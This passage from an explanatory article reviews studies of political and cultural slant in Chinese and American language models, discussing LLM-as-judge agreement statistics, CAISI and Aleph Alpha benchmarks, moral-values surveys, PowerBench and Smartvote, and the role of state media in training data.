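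GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, scored each of the 7,200 answers from 0 to 3 on five signs of Chinese state propaganda, such as slogans and the treatment of dissent. One point on any sign was enough to label an answer "propaganda". So OpenAI's models wrote and translated the questions, gave half of the answers and graded all of them.

| Language | Propaganda: DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high | Anti-US: DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
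|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 82 | 58 | 60 | 0 |
| Traditional Chinese | 29 | 19 | 29 | 0 |
| English | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Each figure is out of 1,200 answers. The gap in propaganda is modest, and GPT-4o flagged the OpenAI model more often on economics and finance in Simplified Chinese (9.8% against 7.8%). The gap in anti-American sentiment is much clearer. But GPT-4o had no label for anti-Chinese sentiment or American propaganda, so the test could not have found a slant toward Washington in either model.

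To check the judge, one person labelled samples of its work. The usual statistic for such a check is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of answers on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random but at its usual rate. GPT-4o and the annotator agreed on 56 of 60 DeepSeek answers, or 93%. The published figures imply that GPT-4o had flagged 15 of the 60 and the annotator 13. (The paper describes a sample of 30 flagged and 30 unflagged answers, but its accuracy and kappa fit only 15 and 45.) Chance agreement is then

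$$p_e = \frac{15}{60} \times \frac{13}{60} + \frac{45}{60} \times \frac{47}{60} = 0.64$$

and kappa is 0.81. For o3-mini-high it is 0.91. Researchers conventionally call both values near-perfect.

These kappas are too high, because GPT-4o had flagged a quarter of the sampled DeepSeek answers but only 3% of DeepSeek's answers overall. If the sample is otherwise typical, reweighting it to match the real proportions lowers DeepSeek's kappa to about 0.63. The annotator also found propaganda in one of the 45 answers that GPT-4o had passed. At that rate, GPT-4o would have missed propaganda in about 25 of DeepSeek's Simplified Chinese answers, about the same as the gap of 24 between the two models. An estimate based on one missed answer is very rough, but it shows that the check was too small to verify a gap of this size.

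The direction of the errors is more informative than kappa. In both samples GPT-4o flagged 15 answers and the annotator 13, so there is no sign that GPT-4o scored the related model more leniently. Crude favouritism would probably have shown up in English too, but so few English answers were flagged that its absence there is weak evidence. The check cannot test the standard itself. If GPT-4o and the annotator apply the same standard for what counts as propaganda, they will agree even if it is unfair. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures measure agreement with one annotator, not whether that annotator was right.

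### Six judges instead of one

Kappa compares two judges. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with missing verdicts and graded scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how often two verdicts on the same answer differ, and $D_e$ is how often two verdicts drawn at random from all the verdicts differ. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.8.

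Suppose five American judges and one Chinese judge label 100 answers. All six call the same 40 slanted and the same 40 not slanted. On the other 20, only the American judges see a slant, so 5 of the 15 pairs of judges disagree on each answer, and $D_o$ is $0.2 \times 5/15 = 0.067$. Of the 600 verdicts, 340 are "slanted", so $D_e$ is 0.49 and alpha is 0.86.

Most journals would accept that alpha, even though the American judges call 60% of the answers slanted and the Chinese judge 40%. In every disagreement, the American judges are the ones calling the answer slanted, but alpha doesn't measure the direction of disagreement. Low agreement doesn't prove bias either, because two careless judges can disagree often and still give each model the right average. An auditor concerned about the judges' origin should publish each judge's results separately.

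*Model Audit* used a panel of one Chinese judge, DeepSeek V3.2, and five American ones: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. It is an online follow-up to a study of how state media influence language models, in which GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models. The follow-up put 828 political prompts to nine newer models in English and Chinese. It machine-translated the replies so that a judge could read both in one language, then asked which was more positive about the leader, country or institution in question.

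According to Fortune (2026), same-family judges had rated the Chinese-language reply more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. With the panel, every model's replies about them were still more favourable in Chinese. The result therefore held when the judges changed, although the models and the treatment of refusals also changed.

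Same-family judging was probably a smaller problem here than it looks, because the judge compared two replies from the same model and any preference for that model's style would have helped both. When a judge compares a Chinese model with an American one, such a preference helps only one of them.

The panel is an improvement, but five of its six judges are American, and two of those are from OpenAI. *Model Audit* publishes only the average over all six, so readers cannot see whether DeepSeek's verdicts differed from the rest. The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. In the study of vision-language models, switching judges halved the ratio of the Chinese models' rate of state-aligned framing to the other models' rate.

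### Three baselines

Even a perfectly consistent judge needs a definition of slant, and audits use at least three. An audit can check whether answers are factually accurate, how close they come to a government's official position, or whether they give competing positions fair space. Any of these could be applied to answers about what happened in Beijing in June 1989.

| Answer | Accuracy | Official Chinese position | Balance |
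|---|---|---|---|
| The army killed civilians while clearing the protests | Correct | Far | One-sided |
| The government restored order after unrest | Leaves out the killings | Close | One-sided |
| The government speaks of restoring order, its critics of a massacre | Correct, but treats a documented fact as an opinion | In between | Balanced |
| "I cannot discuss this" | No errors | Repeats nothing | Not balanced |

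No answer does best in all three columns, so an auditor can change a model's verdict without changing a word of what it wrote.

Accuracy is the least controversial baseline where there are records to check. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and reports that they dismissed some documented facts as "baseless speculation". Those replies are errors by any standard of evidence. But checking accuracy misses slant that comes from the choice of facts. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) explains that Chinese propaganda work aims at "guidance" of public opinion, which includes stressing some facts and drowning out others. A reply about Xinjiang that covers only new roads and rising incomes could be accurate in every sentence.

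Whoever writes a benchmark's answer key also decides which answers count as correct. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) examines Chinese benchmarks built from real exam questions. Most of the material fills a gap, because Western tests seldom cover Chinese literature or traffic rules. But one benchmark, CMMLU, also has a "security study" section with questions on China's armaments and American military strategy. On topics like these, the answer marked correct may simply be the one in a Chinese textbook.

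Balance is also a difficult standard, because equal treatment is not always deserved. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports an imbalance that an equal-treatment test can detect. But the test doesn't show how much criticism each leader deserves, or whether the chatbots are too hard on the Western leaders or too easy on the autocrats.

### The American government's test and a German company's

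CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, measures how closely a model's answers match an official position. It built its own test because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The original version had 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, as Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers align with. An answer that repeated one of a question's four talking points would score 25%.

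In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the underlying rates, which are low. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. The ratio and the rates are both fair descriptions, but the ratio sounds much worse.

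Three months later, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warned readers not to compare these scores with the earlier ones, because it had since added questions and narratives, and the scores depend on which ones are included.

Choosing the narratives for the list also requires political judgement. A talking point can be false (a denial of a documented killing), contested (that Taiwan belongs to China), or true but convenient for the Party (that poverty in China has fallen sharply). Calling the narratives "inaccurate and misleading" should exclude the true ones, but whether a true statement misleads is a matter of opinion. In its announcement, CAISI says it built its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, but it doesn't explain who chose the narratives or by what rule.

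CAISI has a stake in the result too. Its official tasks include representing American interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. In the September announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", a much broader claim than an alignment score can support.

Aleph Alpha's September 2026 benchmark, whose questions the company picked by hand, measures how often models give balanced replies. According to Jarvis AI, Mistral Small gave balanced replies 92% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 70%, while none of the six Chinese models exceeded 41%. The gap between the French and American models is 22 points, not far below the 29 points between the American model and the most balanced Chinese one, so the developer's country is not the only thing that affects balance.

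Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in the comparison. It sells industry and government what it calls a "sovereign offering", and customers are more likely to buy it if Chinese models look untrustworthy. Jarvis AI points this out and adds that Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, so others can check them.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a score depends on the baseline. It refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions, and each refusal counted as a failure to give a balanced answer. Under CAISI's definition, a refusal repeats no talking points, so refusing would lower the model's alignment score, which would count in its favour, unless CAISI handles refusals separately. *Model Audit* excludes refusals. On the remaining replies, it ranks V4 Pro as the most pro-China of its nine models, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of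 V4 Pro covers only the model's abilities and costs, so it doesn't include an alignment score.

### For and against a liberal-democratic standard

Some audits openly judge answers from one political tradition. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China lean, for example, refers to a Western liberal-democratic perspective.

There are decent reasons to score answers by democratic norms. When a government jails its critics, it removes one side of the argument, so giving its account half the space rewards the censorship. Many of the people who commission audits also live in democracies and want to know whether a model will undermine the norms they live by. Their own norms are the right standard for that purpose, just as a Chinese ministry would use Chinese ones. Readers can also challenge a standard more easily when it is stated openly.

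The objection is that the scoring standard is itself one of the disputed positions. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford responds to CAISI's finding by saying that a model trained on Chinese data reflects Chinese perspectives. By the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on American text reflects American perspectives, but a test that counts only Chinese narratives won't detect them. American models then score close to zero partly because of how the auditor built the scale.

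Hartford's remark explains the difference but doesn't refute it, because training data is one way a country shapes a model's answers. Training on Chinese data also doesn't guarantee that a model will give the official answer. When Ozerov asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

The objection is strongest on questions of value, such as whether public order matters more than a free press. These questions have no answer that is independent of politics, so an auditor who labels one side "bias" is measuring disagreement with their own view. Factual questions, such as whether the army fired on civilians, do have such an answer, and a liberal-democratic auditor and a Confucian one should score them the same way.

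### Comparing models only with one another

An auditor can avoid choosing a neutral point by reporting only how models differ. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan did this in *Hawkish AI?* with more than 400 international crises. They found that DeepSeek's preferences resembled those of models identified in earlier tests as prone to escalation. A foreign ministry can use that finding without first deciding how often a state should escalate.

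This suits the origin imprint, which is a difference between models and so needs no neutral point. But if every model repeats the same falsehood, comparing them won't reveal it. Comparing one model's replies in two languages can also mislead. For V4 Pro, the panel found the Chinese reply about China more favourable only 59% of the time, because the English replies were already strongly pro-China. *Model Audit* notes that in English the model called the Chinese legal system "fundamentally fair and just". Judges are also still needed to decide which of two replies is more favourable, and "firm leadership" may sound like praise to one judge and a warning to another.

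Treating the average model as neutral doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which models the auditor includes. In the audit of US–China tensions, the eleven models average −0.28, the same as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score, so Gemini would count as neutral. Without the five Chinese models, the average is +0.11 and Gemini is the most pro-Chinese of the remaining six. The gap between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.69 points in both cases.

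## General moral values and state-sensitive topics give different results

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the topic. Guey and colleagues found a much larger gap on Taiwan than on alternatives to the dollar, and Lim and Röttger found a much larger one on the Uyghurs than on trade. Pan and Xu found that the questions Chinese models refused were mostly sensitive ones. But all of these topics concern China, and people who read that a model has "Chinese values" may also expect it to answer differently about divorce, loyalty or punishment.

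Studies of such general values mostly find that models resemble one another, regardless of origin. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 dilemmas in which each choice expresses a value, such as security or independence. The correlation between the results of every pair of models was at least 0.99, while the 47 human participants varied a good deal. The correlations appear to compare ten totals, one for each value, so they show that the models prioritise values in nearly the same way, but two models could still decide many individual dilemmas differently.

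### Twenty models and two moral surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, by Haslett, Huang and colleagues, is the most direct test of national differences in moral values. It used two surveys to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, from 1 to 5. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers also took 19 actions from the World Values Survey, such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, which respondents rate from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

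The researchers chose these 19 items partly because some other parts of the survey, including questions about security and political regimes, have no Chinese answers. The comparison therefore leaves out the topics on which Chinese law gives developers the most reason to intervene.

The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants for the first survey, and from 2,808 and 2,357 for the second. Each model answered each survey 20 times in each condition, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then standardised the answers within each person and each model, and calculated the cosine similarity between every model and every person:

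$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two lists of standardised answers. The result is 1 if the patterns are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Because the answers are standardised, it equals the ordinary correlation. It measures whether a model and a person rate the same actions as more justifiable than others, and ignores how permissive either is overall.

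A regression then related the similarity to nationality and origin:

$$\text{similarity} = \beta_0 + \beta_N N + \beta_O O + \beta_{NO}\, N O$$

$N$ is +0.5 for a Chinese participant and −0.5 for an American one, and $O$ codes the model's developer country the same way. $\beta_N$ shows which population the models resemble more. $\beta_{NO}$ shows whether that resemblance differs between Chinese and American models, so it is the coefficient relevant to an origin imprint.

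On the World Values Survey items, $\beta_N$ was −0.30 and $\beta_{NO}$ was 0.03, so models from both countries were closer to American participants than to Chinese ones, American models by 0.315 and Chinese models by 0.285. The American lean was thus about a tenth smaller in Chinese models. On the moral foundations questionnaire, origin made no detectable difference (p > 0.7).

The prompt's language and assigned persona affected the models' answers more than the developer's country did, though all three effects were small. In a second regression on the World Values Survey items, models were 0.042 closer to people whose language matched the prompt, 0.038 closer to people whose nationality matched the persona, and 0.008 closer to people from the developer's own country.

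A few subjects account for much of the American lean. On the moral foundations questionnaire, Americans and models rated the statements about care highly, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Removing these statements reduced the nationality effect by about a third. On the other survey, models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, which is some evidence that their developers did not tune them to Chinese public opinion.

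### What "more like Americans" means

On the moral foundations questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The study uses the same measure to compare models with people.

This can happen if the Chinese participants agreed less with one another. Suppose we scale each person's standardised answers to a vector $u_i$ of length 1, and do the same for a model's answers, $m$. If $\bar{u}$ is the average vector of a country's $n$ participants, the model's average similarity to them is

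$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m \cdot u_i = m \cdot \bar{u} = R \cos(m, \bar{u})$$

where $R$ is the length of $\bar{u}$. $R$ is 1 if everyone in the country gives the same pattern of answers, and it falls toward zero as people disagree. A model can therefore score as less similar to Chinese people because it is further from the typical Chinese pattern, or because Chinese participants are further from one another.

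Suppose $R$ is 0.3 for the Chinese sample and 0.5 for the American one, and the two typical patterns have a similarity of 0.7. The Chinese average then has a similarity of 0.30 to individual Chinese people and $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$ to individual Americans, which reproduces the strange result. A model with a similarity of 0.8 to both typical patterns would score 0.24 with Chinese people and 0.40 with Americans. It would appear to lean clearly American although it is equally close to both patterns.

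Haslett and colleagues noticed the problem and checked that all 20 models had a larger American lean than the Chinese average. But the model in the example would also pass this check, with a lean of 0.16 against 0.05. A better test would be to compare each model with each country's typical pattern, because this removes $R$.

The lean is more convincing on the World Values Survey items, where the average Chinese answers did resemble Chinese individuals more and the differences come from recognisable subjects such as casual sex. Unequal agreement within the two samples could still have made the lean look larger or smaller than it is.

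Measuring the imprint by comparing models with people can also miss differences between the models. The interaction $\beta_{NO}$ detects a difference between Chinese and American models only if it makes one group relatively closer to Chinese or to American people. Two models could disagree about euthanasia and divorce and still be equally close to both populations, so a small interaction doesn't prove that the models gave the same answers. Comparing the two groups of models directly, question by question, would test that.

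### Fifteen models and 77,000 pairs

The regression treated each person-model pair as a separate observation. The main analysis of the World Values Survey items included 5,165 people and 15 models, which makes about 77,000 pairs. But extra human participants, like extra runs of the same model, add almost no evidence about Chinese and American models in general.

Suppose the American lean varies between models from the same country with a standard deviation of 0.05. With eight Chinese and seven American models, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

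$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{7}} \approx 0.026$$

The measured difference of 0.03 would then be compatible with a true difference from about −0.03 to 0.09. It could easily be chance, but the true difference could also be three times as large as the measured one, which would still be less than a third of the American lean that all the models share. The uncertainty may be greater than this range suggests because the ten American models come from only four companies.

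The main analysis covers 15 models because the researchers excluded any model that refused at least one item in all 20 runs. This removed Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5. Abortion was one of the refused items. When the prompt assigned a nationality, only three models had to be excluded, and the item-by-item results followed the same pattern, so refusals probably did not create the main finding. The researchers could have kept all 20 models by calculating similarity from the items each model did answer.

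Some smaller studies reached the opposite conclusion. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's dimensions, which describe national cultures by traits such as indulgence. Together, its two Chinese models closely matched Chinese culture, although DeepSeek scored as the most indulgent of all the models, which did not fit that culture. The study questioned each model in its "native" language, so the Chinese prompts could explain the match. Haslett and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison of only two models per country, which found collectivist values in the Chinese models and individualist values in the American ones.

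### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, covers both general values and state-sensitive topics with one method. The researchers used a simple "tell me about" request to have 19 models from eight countries describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated the writer's probable opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive.

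The researchers labelled the people with 61 tags based on a scheme for coding party manifestos. The tags record what a person supports or opposes, such as the European Union, equality or the People's Republic of China. The researchers averaged each model's ratings for each tag in each language, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the averages vary. The first direction accounted for 54.7% of the variation and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, with answers in Western languages toward the progressive end. The second, related partly to criticism of China, accounted for 11.3%.

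Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minorities and human rights. The two models made for Arabic speakers differed most from the rest. The Chinese models stood out for their harsh treatment of people who oppose the People's Republic. The method was the same for every tag, so a difference in answer format cannot explain why criticism of China stood out more than general values did.

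The clearest example in the paper is less useful as evidence of an imprint because it changes the language along with the model's country of origin. American models questioned in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models questioned in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. The regional averages separate country from language better, but not fully, because the researchers questioned each model only in the languages it supports. A region whose models support fewer languages has a different mix of languages in its average.

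Each model also judged its own text, so a difference in how the models judge could look like a difference in how they describe people.

Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive values, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those associated with central planning. The two also differed in how they treated supporters of the United States and Europe compared with supporters of China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Baidu was building for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. The study included four Chinese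 models, so choosing other companies could easily have changed the national average.

The paper was published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter given how widely people use these models.

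### Whom models help to gain power

If developers gave their models a general loyalty to their own country, it should also appear in responses to requests unrelated to official positions. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PowerBench* with 12 American and 12 Chinese models. They wrote 576 requests for help with gaining or removing power. In one, a recent PhD graduate asks how to become the sole licensing officer of a large scholarly archive, a post that would replace a vote of all its contributors.

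The requests are of three kinds. In the first, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In the second, which the researchers call disempowerment, another party loses power and the user gains nothing. In the third, a power grab, the user takes power from someone else. As a control, the researchers added 192 requests that don't shift power but that a cautious model might still refuse, such as requests for dark fiction.

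The researchers then varied the nationalities of the user, given in the system prompt, and the target, given in the request. Each request appeared in both directions, for example with an American user and a Chinese target and then the reverse. A model that refuses a lot will refuse in both directions, so its general caution cancels out. The researchers also swapped pairs of countries that are equally close to the United States and China. These serve as a placebo comparison for national bias, since the direction should make no consistent difference.

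They measured bias from the requests on which the model's decision changed after the swap:

$$\frac{b - c}{b + c}$$

where $b$ is the number of requests that changed from help to refusal, and $c$ is the number that changed from refusal to help. If 30 changed one way and 20 the other, the score is 0.2. Random changes also produce some imbalance, so the researchers subtracted the size that chance alone would give.

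The average bias on the power requests was 0.14 above chance when one party was American or from a US ally and the other was Chinese or from a Chinese ally. It was −0.004 for the neutral pairs, so the method did not produce a bias where none should exist. The practical effect was small, since reversing the countries changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The models were somewhat more willing to help someone take power away from the American side than from the Chinese side, and this bias did not follow the developer's country. Across all models, the odds of refusing such a disempowerment request were 0.83 times as high when the target was on the American side as when it was on the Chinese side. If models had favoured their home countries, this ratio would have been above 1 for American models and below 1 for Chinese ones. It was 0.78 for American models and 0.87 for Chinese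 ones. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.43), and home favouritism would have made the American models' ratio the higher of the two.

Twelve models per country are too few to rule out a small effect. The nationality requests were all in English, and the models answered without reasoning first. The countries aligned with China are also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions, so part of the bias may be due to those traits. A DeepSeek model judged all the replies, but its judgments on a sample agreed well with an OpenAI model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.77 to 0.80).

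PowerBench offers weak evidence of a different origin effect. Its published rates, averaged by country, show that Chinese models refused 15.4% of the power requests and American models 12.1% before the researchers added nationalities. On the control requests, the rates were almost equal, at 20.5% and 20.1%. Martorell and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries on the power requests alone (p = 0.067), but the gap was significantly larger on those requests than on the control requests (p = 0.017). Chinese models may therefore be a little more cautious about shifts in power, whichever country would gain, but this is one result among many tests and needs to be replicated.

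### The same policy with a different sponsor

A country's name can also affect how models judge a policy. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. The text varied only in whether it named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as the proposal's supporter. The models gave only a number in one condition and added a short justification in the other.

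| Model | US sponsor, number only | China, number only | US sponsor, with reason | China, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese model, differed from three American models in what looked like an effect of origin, but the difference disappeared when the models had to give a short reason for their scores. When the models gave only a score, the American ones rated a proposal 14 to 35 points lower if China supported it, while DeepSeek rated it only 0.4 points lower. When they also had to give a reason, DeepSeek's penalty rose to 13.3 points, between GPT-5's 12.0 and Gemini's 15.8.

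DeepSeek's justifications cited concerns about data sharing and trust when the sponsor was China. They were harsher about Russia, whose average score fell from 81.0 to 47.8. It is unclear whether writing a reason revealed an existing judgement that the score alone did not show, or created a new one. Chupilkin recommends testing both with and without justifications. People who use a model for policy work will often ask for reasons, so the format with justifications is probably closer to actual use.

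The experiment tested only one Chinese model, and each figure in the table averages 20 answers about two proposals, so the results can't show how Chinese models in general treat Chinese sponsorship. They still show that using a single answer format could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about those models.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* found that a model's country of origin does not always predict which national account of history it prefers. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues described 14 historical events involving the United States and China to four models and gave them each country's account. The models could choose one account, call both equally correct or reject both. GPT-4o mini chose the American account in 81% of its answers, and the Russian model GigaChat did so in 71%. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 chose the American account in 31% and the Chinese one in 21%, and called them equally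 correct in 38%. Meta's Llama 4 chose the American account in 29% and the Chinese one in 24%, and called them equally correct in 43%, so its answers were much closer to Qwen2.5's than to those of GPT-4o mini, the other American model.

Wording mattered here too. When the prompt stated which country held which view, GigaChat's preference for the American account fell from 71% to 14%, and its usual answer was that the accounts were equally correct. The sample is small, with 42 answers per model in each condition. Still, a Chinese model does not automatically give pro-China answers on a topic that concerns China. These events include the early American sanctions against the People's Republic, on which Beijing is not neutral.

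### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

The broadest comparison of models by country of origin on ordinary domestic politics uses Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire. Barmettler gave it to 72 models and kept 66, after excluding some that refused too often. He compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament on 67 questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage.

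All 66 models fell into a small area left of the parliament's centre, and developer country did not predict a model's position within that area (p = 0.872). Average agreement was 92.3% among nineteen leading models from different families, compared with 88.6% among members of the same Swiss party.

The method may exaggerate the agreement somewhat. Barmettler scored missing answers at the midpoint, which makes models that refuse the same questions look alike. He also placed the models on dimensions he calculated from Swiss politicians' answers, so the map may not show differences between the models if the politicians don't differ in the same ways. Neither problem seems large enough to hide a major division between Chinese and Western models on Swiss policy.

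Barmettler then used the 48 referendums described earlier to test whether the leftward lean also appeared in concrete decisions. He ranked six parties from left to right and, for each of eight leading models, correlated this ranking with the model's agreement with each party. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire but +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most with parties at or near the centre. The models' average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

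A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55), though a sample of eight models can reveal only a very strong relationship. Barmettler's main explanation is that models agree with progressive principles but become cautious when a specific law would change something. Grok voted yes on only 6% of the proposals and Mistral on 17%, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This looks like nay-saying, a tendency to answer no regardless of content, which would look like a shift to the right whenever left-wing parties propose more of the changes.

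The change from four answer options to yes or no may also have contributed, although Barmettler argues that it could not have reversed the correlation. A finding such as "Chinese and American models share the same politics" should therefore name the test behind it, because models that agree on principles might vote differently on laws. The referendum test included only two Chinese models.

### Why the models might agree on morals and differ on China

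The models probably agree partly because developers in both countries train on much of the same web text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English, and a Chinese company that wants a capable model needs that text too. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) attributes the Western lean of language models partly to such unbalanced data and to unequal participation in the internet.

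Barmettler doubts that web text is the main cause, because Chinese and Western models also converged when he questioned them in German. This is weak evidence, because the models would probably agree in German if their developers had all trained them on the same German websites.

Chinese models may also have acquired American values through training on the outputs of American models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of GPT models, and there are anecdotes of DeepSeek models introducing themselves as GPT-4. As Haslett and colleagues point out, copying would explain how American values reached Chinese models but not why the American models had them. It also doesn't fit the timing of some of the evidence well, because US agencies allege distillation campaigns going back to at least late 2024, but the American lean also appeared in Baichuan 2 and Yi-34B, which came out in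 2023. Their developers may have used outputs from American models earlier, but nobody has measured whether models that copied more have more American values.

Developers also train their assistants toward similar goals. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists similar model designs, the same task of predicting the next piece of text, and overlapping post-training methods as causes of uniform answers. Post-training usually aims to make the assistant harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the moral foundations questionnaire measures as care. That could explain why models from both countries rate care as highly as Americans do. It explains less about their answers on divorce or casual sex, unless developers also consider disapproval of them harmful.

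Shared text, copied answers and similar training should make models agree on Taiwan and Chinese dissidents too, so they don't explain why models differ on those topics. The most obvious explanation is Chinese regulation. "Core socialist values" could in principle cover a great deal of morality, but the specific prohibitions in the 2023 rules mainly concern state-sensitive topics, so a developer can meet them without changing what a model says about euthanasia. If regulation is the main cause of the gap, the gap should be largest on restricted topics and close to zero on unrestricted ones. Most of the evidence fits this, including the null results from PowerBench and Smartvote. The history study fits less well, since Qwen did not take China's side. Qwen's developer may never have trained it on those events, or regulators may care less about them.

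The surveys may also not be sensitive enough to detect national differences. The moral foundations questionnaire barely separated Chinese from American participants by the measure used, so it was unlikely to separate their models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) suggests why national averages are a poor basis for comparison. It sorts people into five types by their values and finds that countries differ mainly in their mix of types. The models cluster at the edge of the human range, and the larger commercial ones are closest to optimistic and open-minded types. A model may therefore resemble Americans because it resembles a type of person who is more common in the United States but can also be found in Shanghai.

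PowerBench and the comparison of models on Smartvote both found little effect of developer country without using Chinese and American people as a reference point, so coarse surveys cannot be the whole explanation. The most plausible account is that models share a moral outlook because of shared text and similar training, with targeted changes on topics that matter to the Chinese state. The evidence for copying is much weaker.

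This account depends largely on comparing different studies. Researchers have mostly measured moral values with closed questions and state-sensitive topics with open writing, so the format could explain part of the contrast. Two studies make that less likely. Guey and colleagues found a clear gap even though they used closed questions about China, and Buyl and colleagues used open descriptions throughout and found that opposition to the People's Republic stood out. But the surveys can't show whether a model that rates loyalty and care like an American on a five-point scale would give different advice to someone deciding whether to put a parent in a nursing home.

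## Training data or post-training: where the imprint comes from

The Chinese government can influence what a model writes about China in two ways. It scripts and censors much of the Chinese text that developers everywhere train on, and it regulates Chinese developers, who can adjust their own models in post-training. The effect of text that every developer trains on largely cancels out when models are compared by country, so this text adds to the origin imprint only if Chinese developers use more of it because they are Chinese. Each developer post-trains its own model, so a gap that arises in post-training is a difference between developers, whether or not they intended it.

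Where a slant comes from also matters to anyone who wants to remove it. A company that downloads a model can afford to redo some of the post-training, but rarely the pretraining.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the source of the imprint. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues trace pro-government answers to the training text. Bladon and Bent argue in their title that the cause is "the Humans, Not the Data".

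### State media in web crawls

Waight and colleagues published six linked studies in *Nature*. For the first, they collected about 423,000 newspaper articles that the Chinese government had probably scripted, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for passages from these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. A page counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of the articles. Two assistants read a sample of matched pages and articles just above this threshold, and one judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, while the other put it at 95%.

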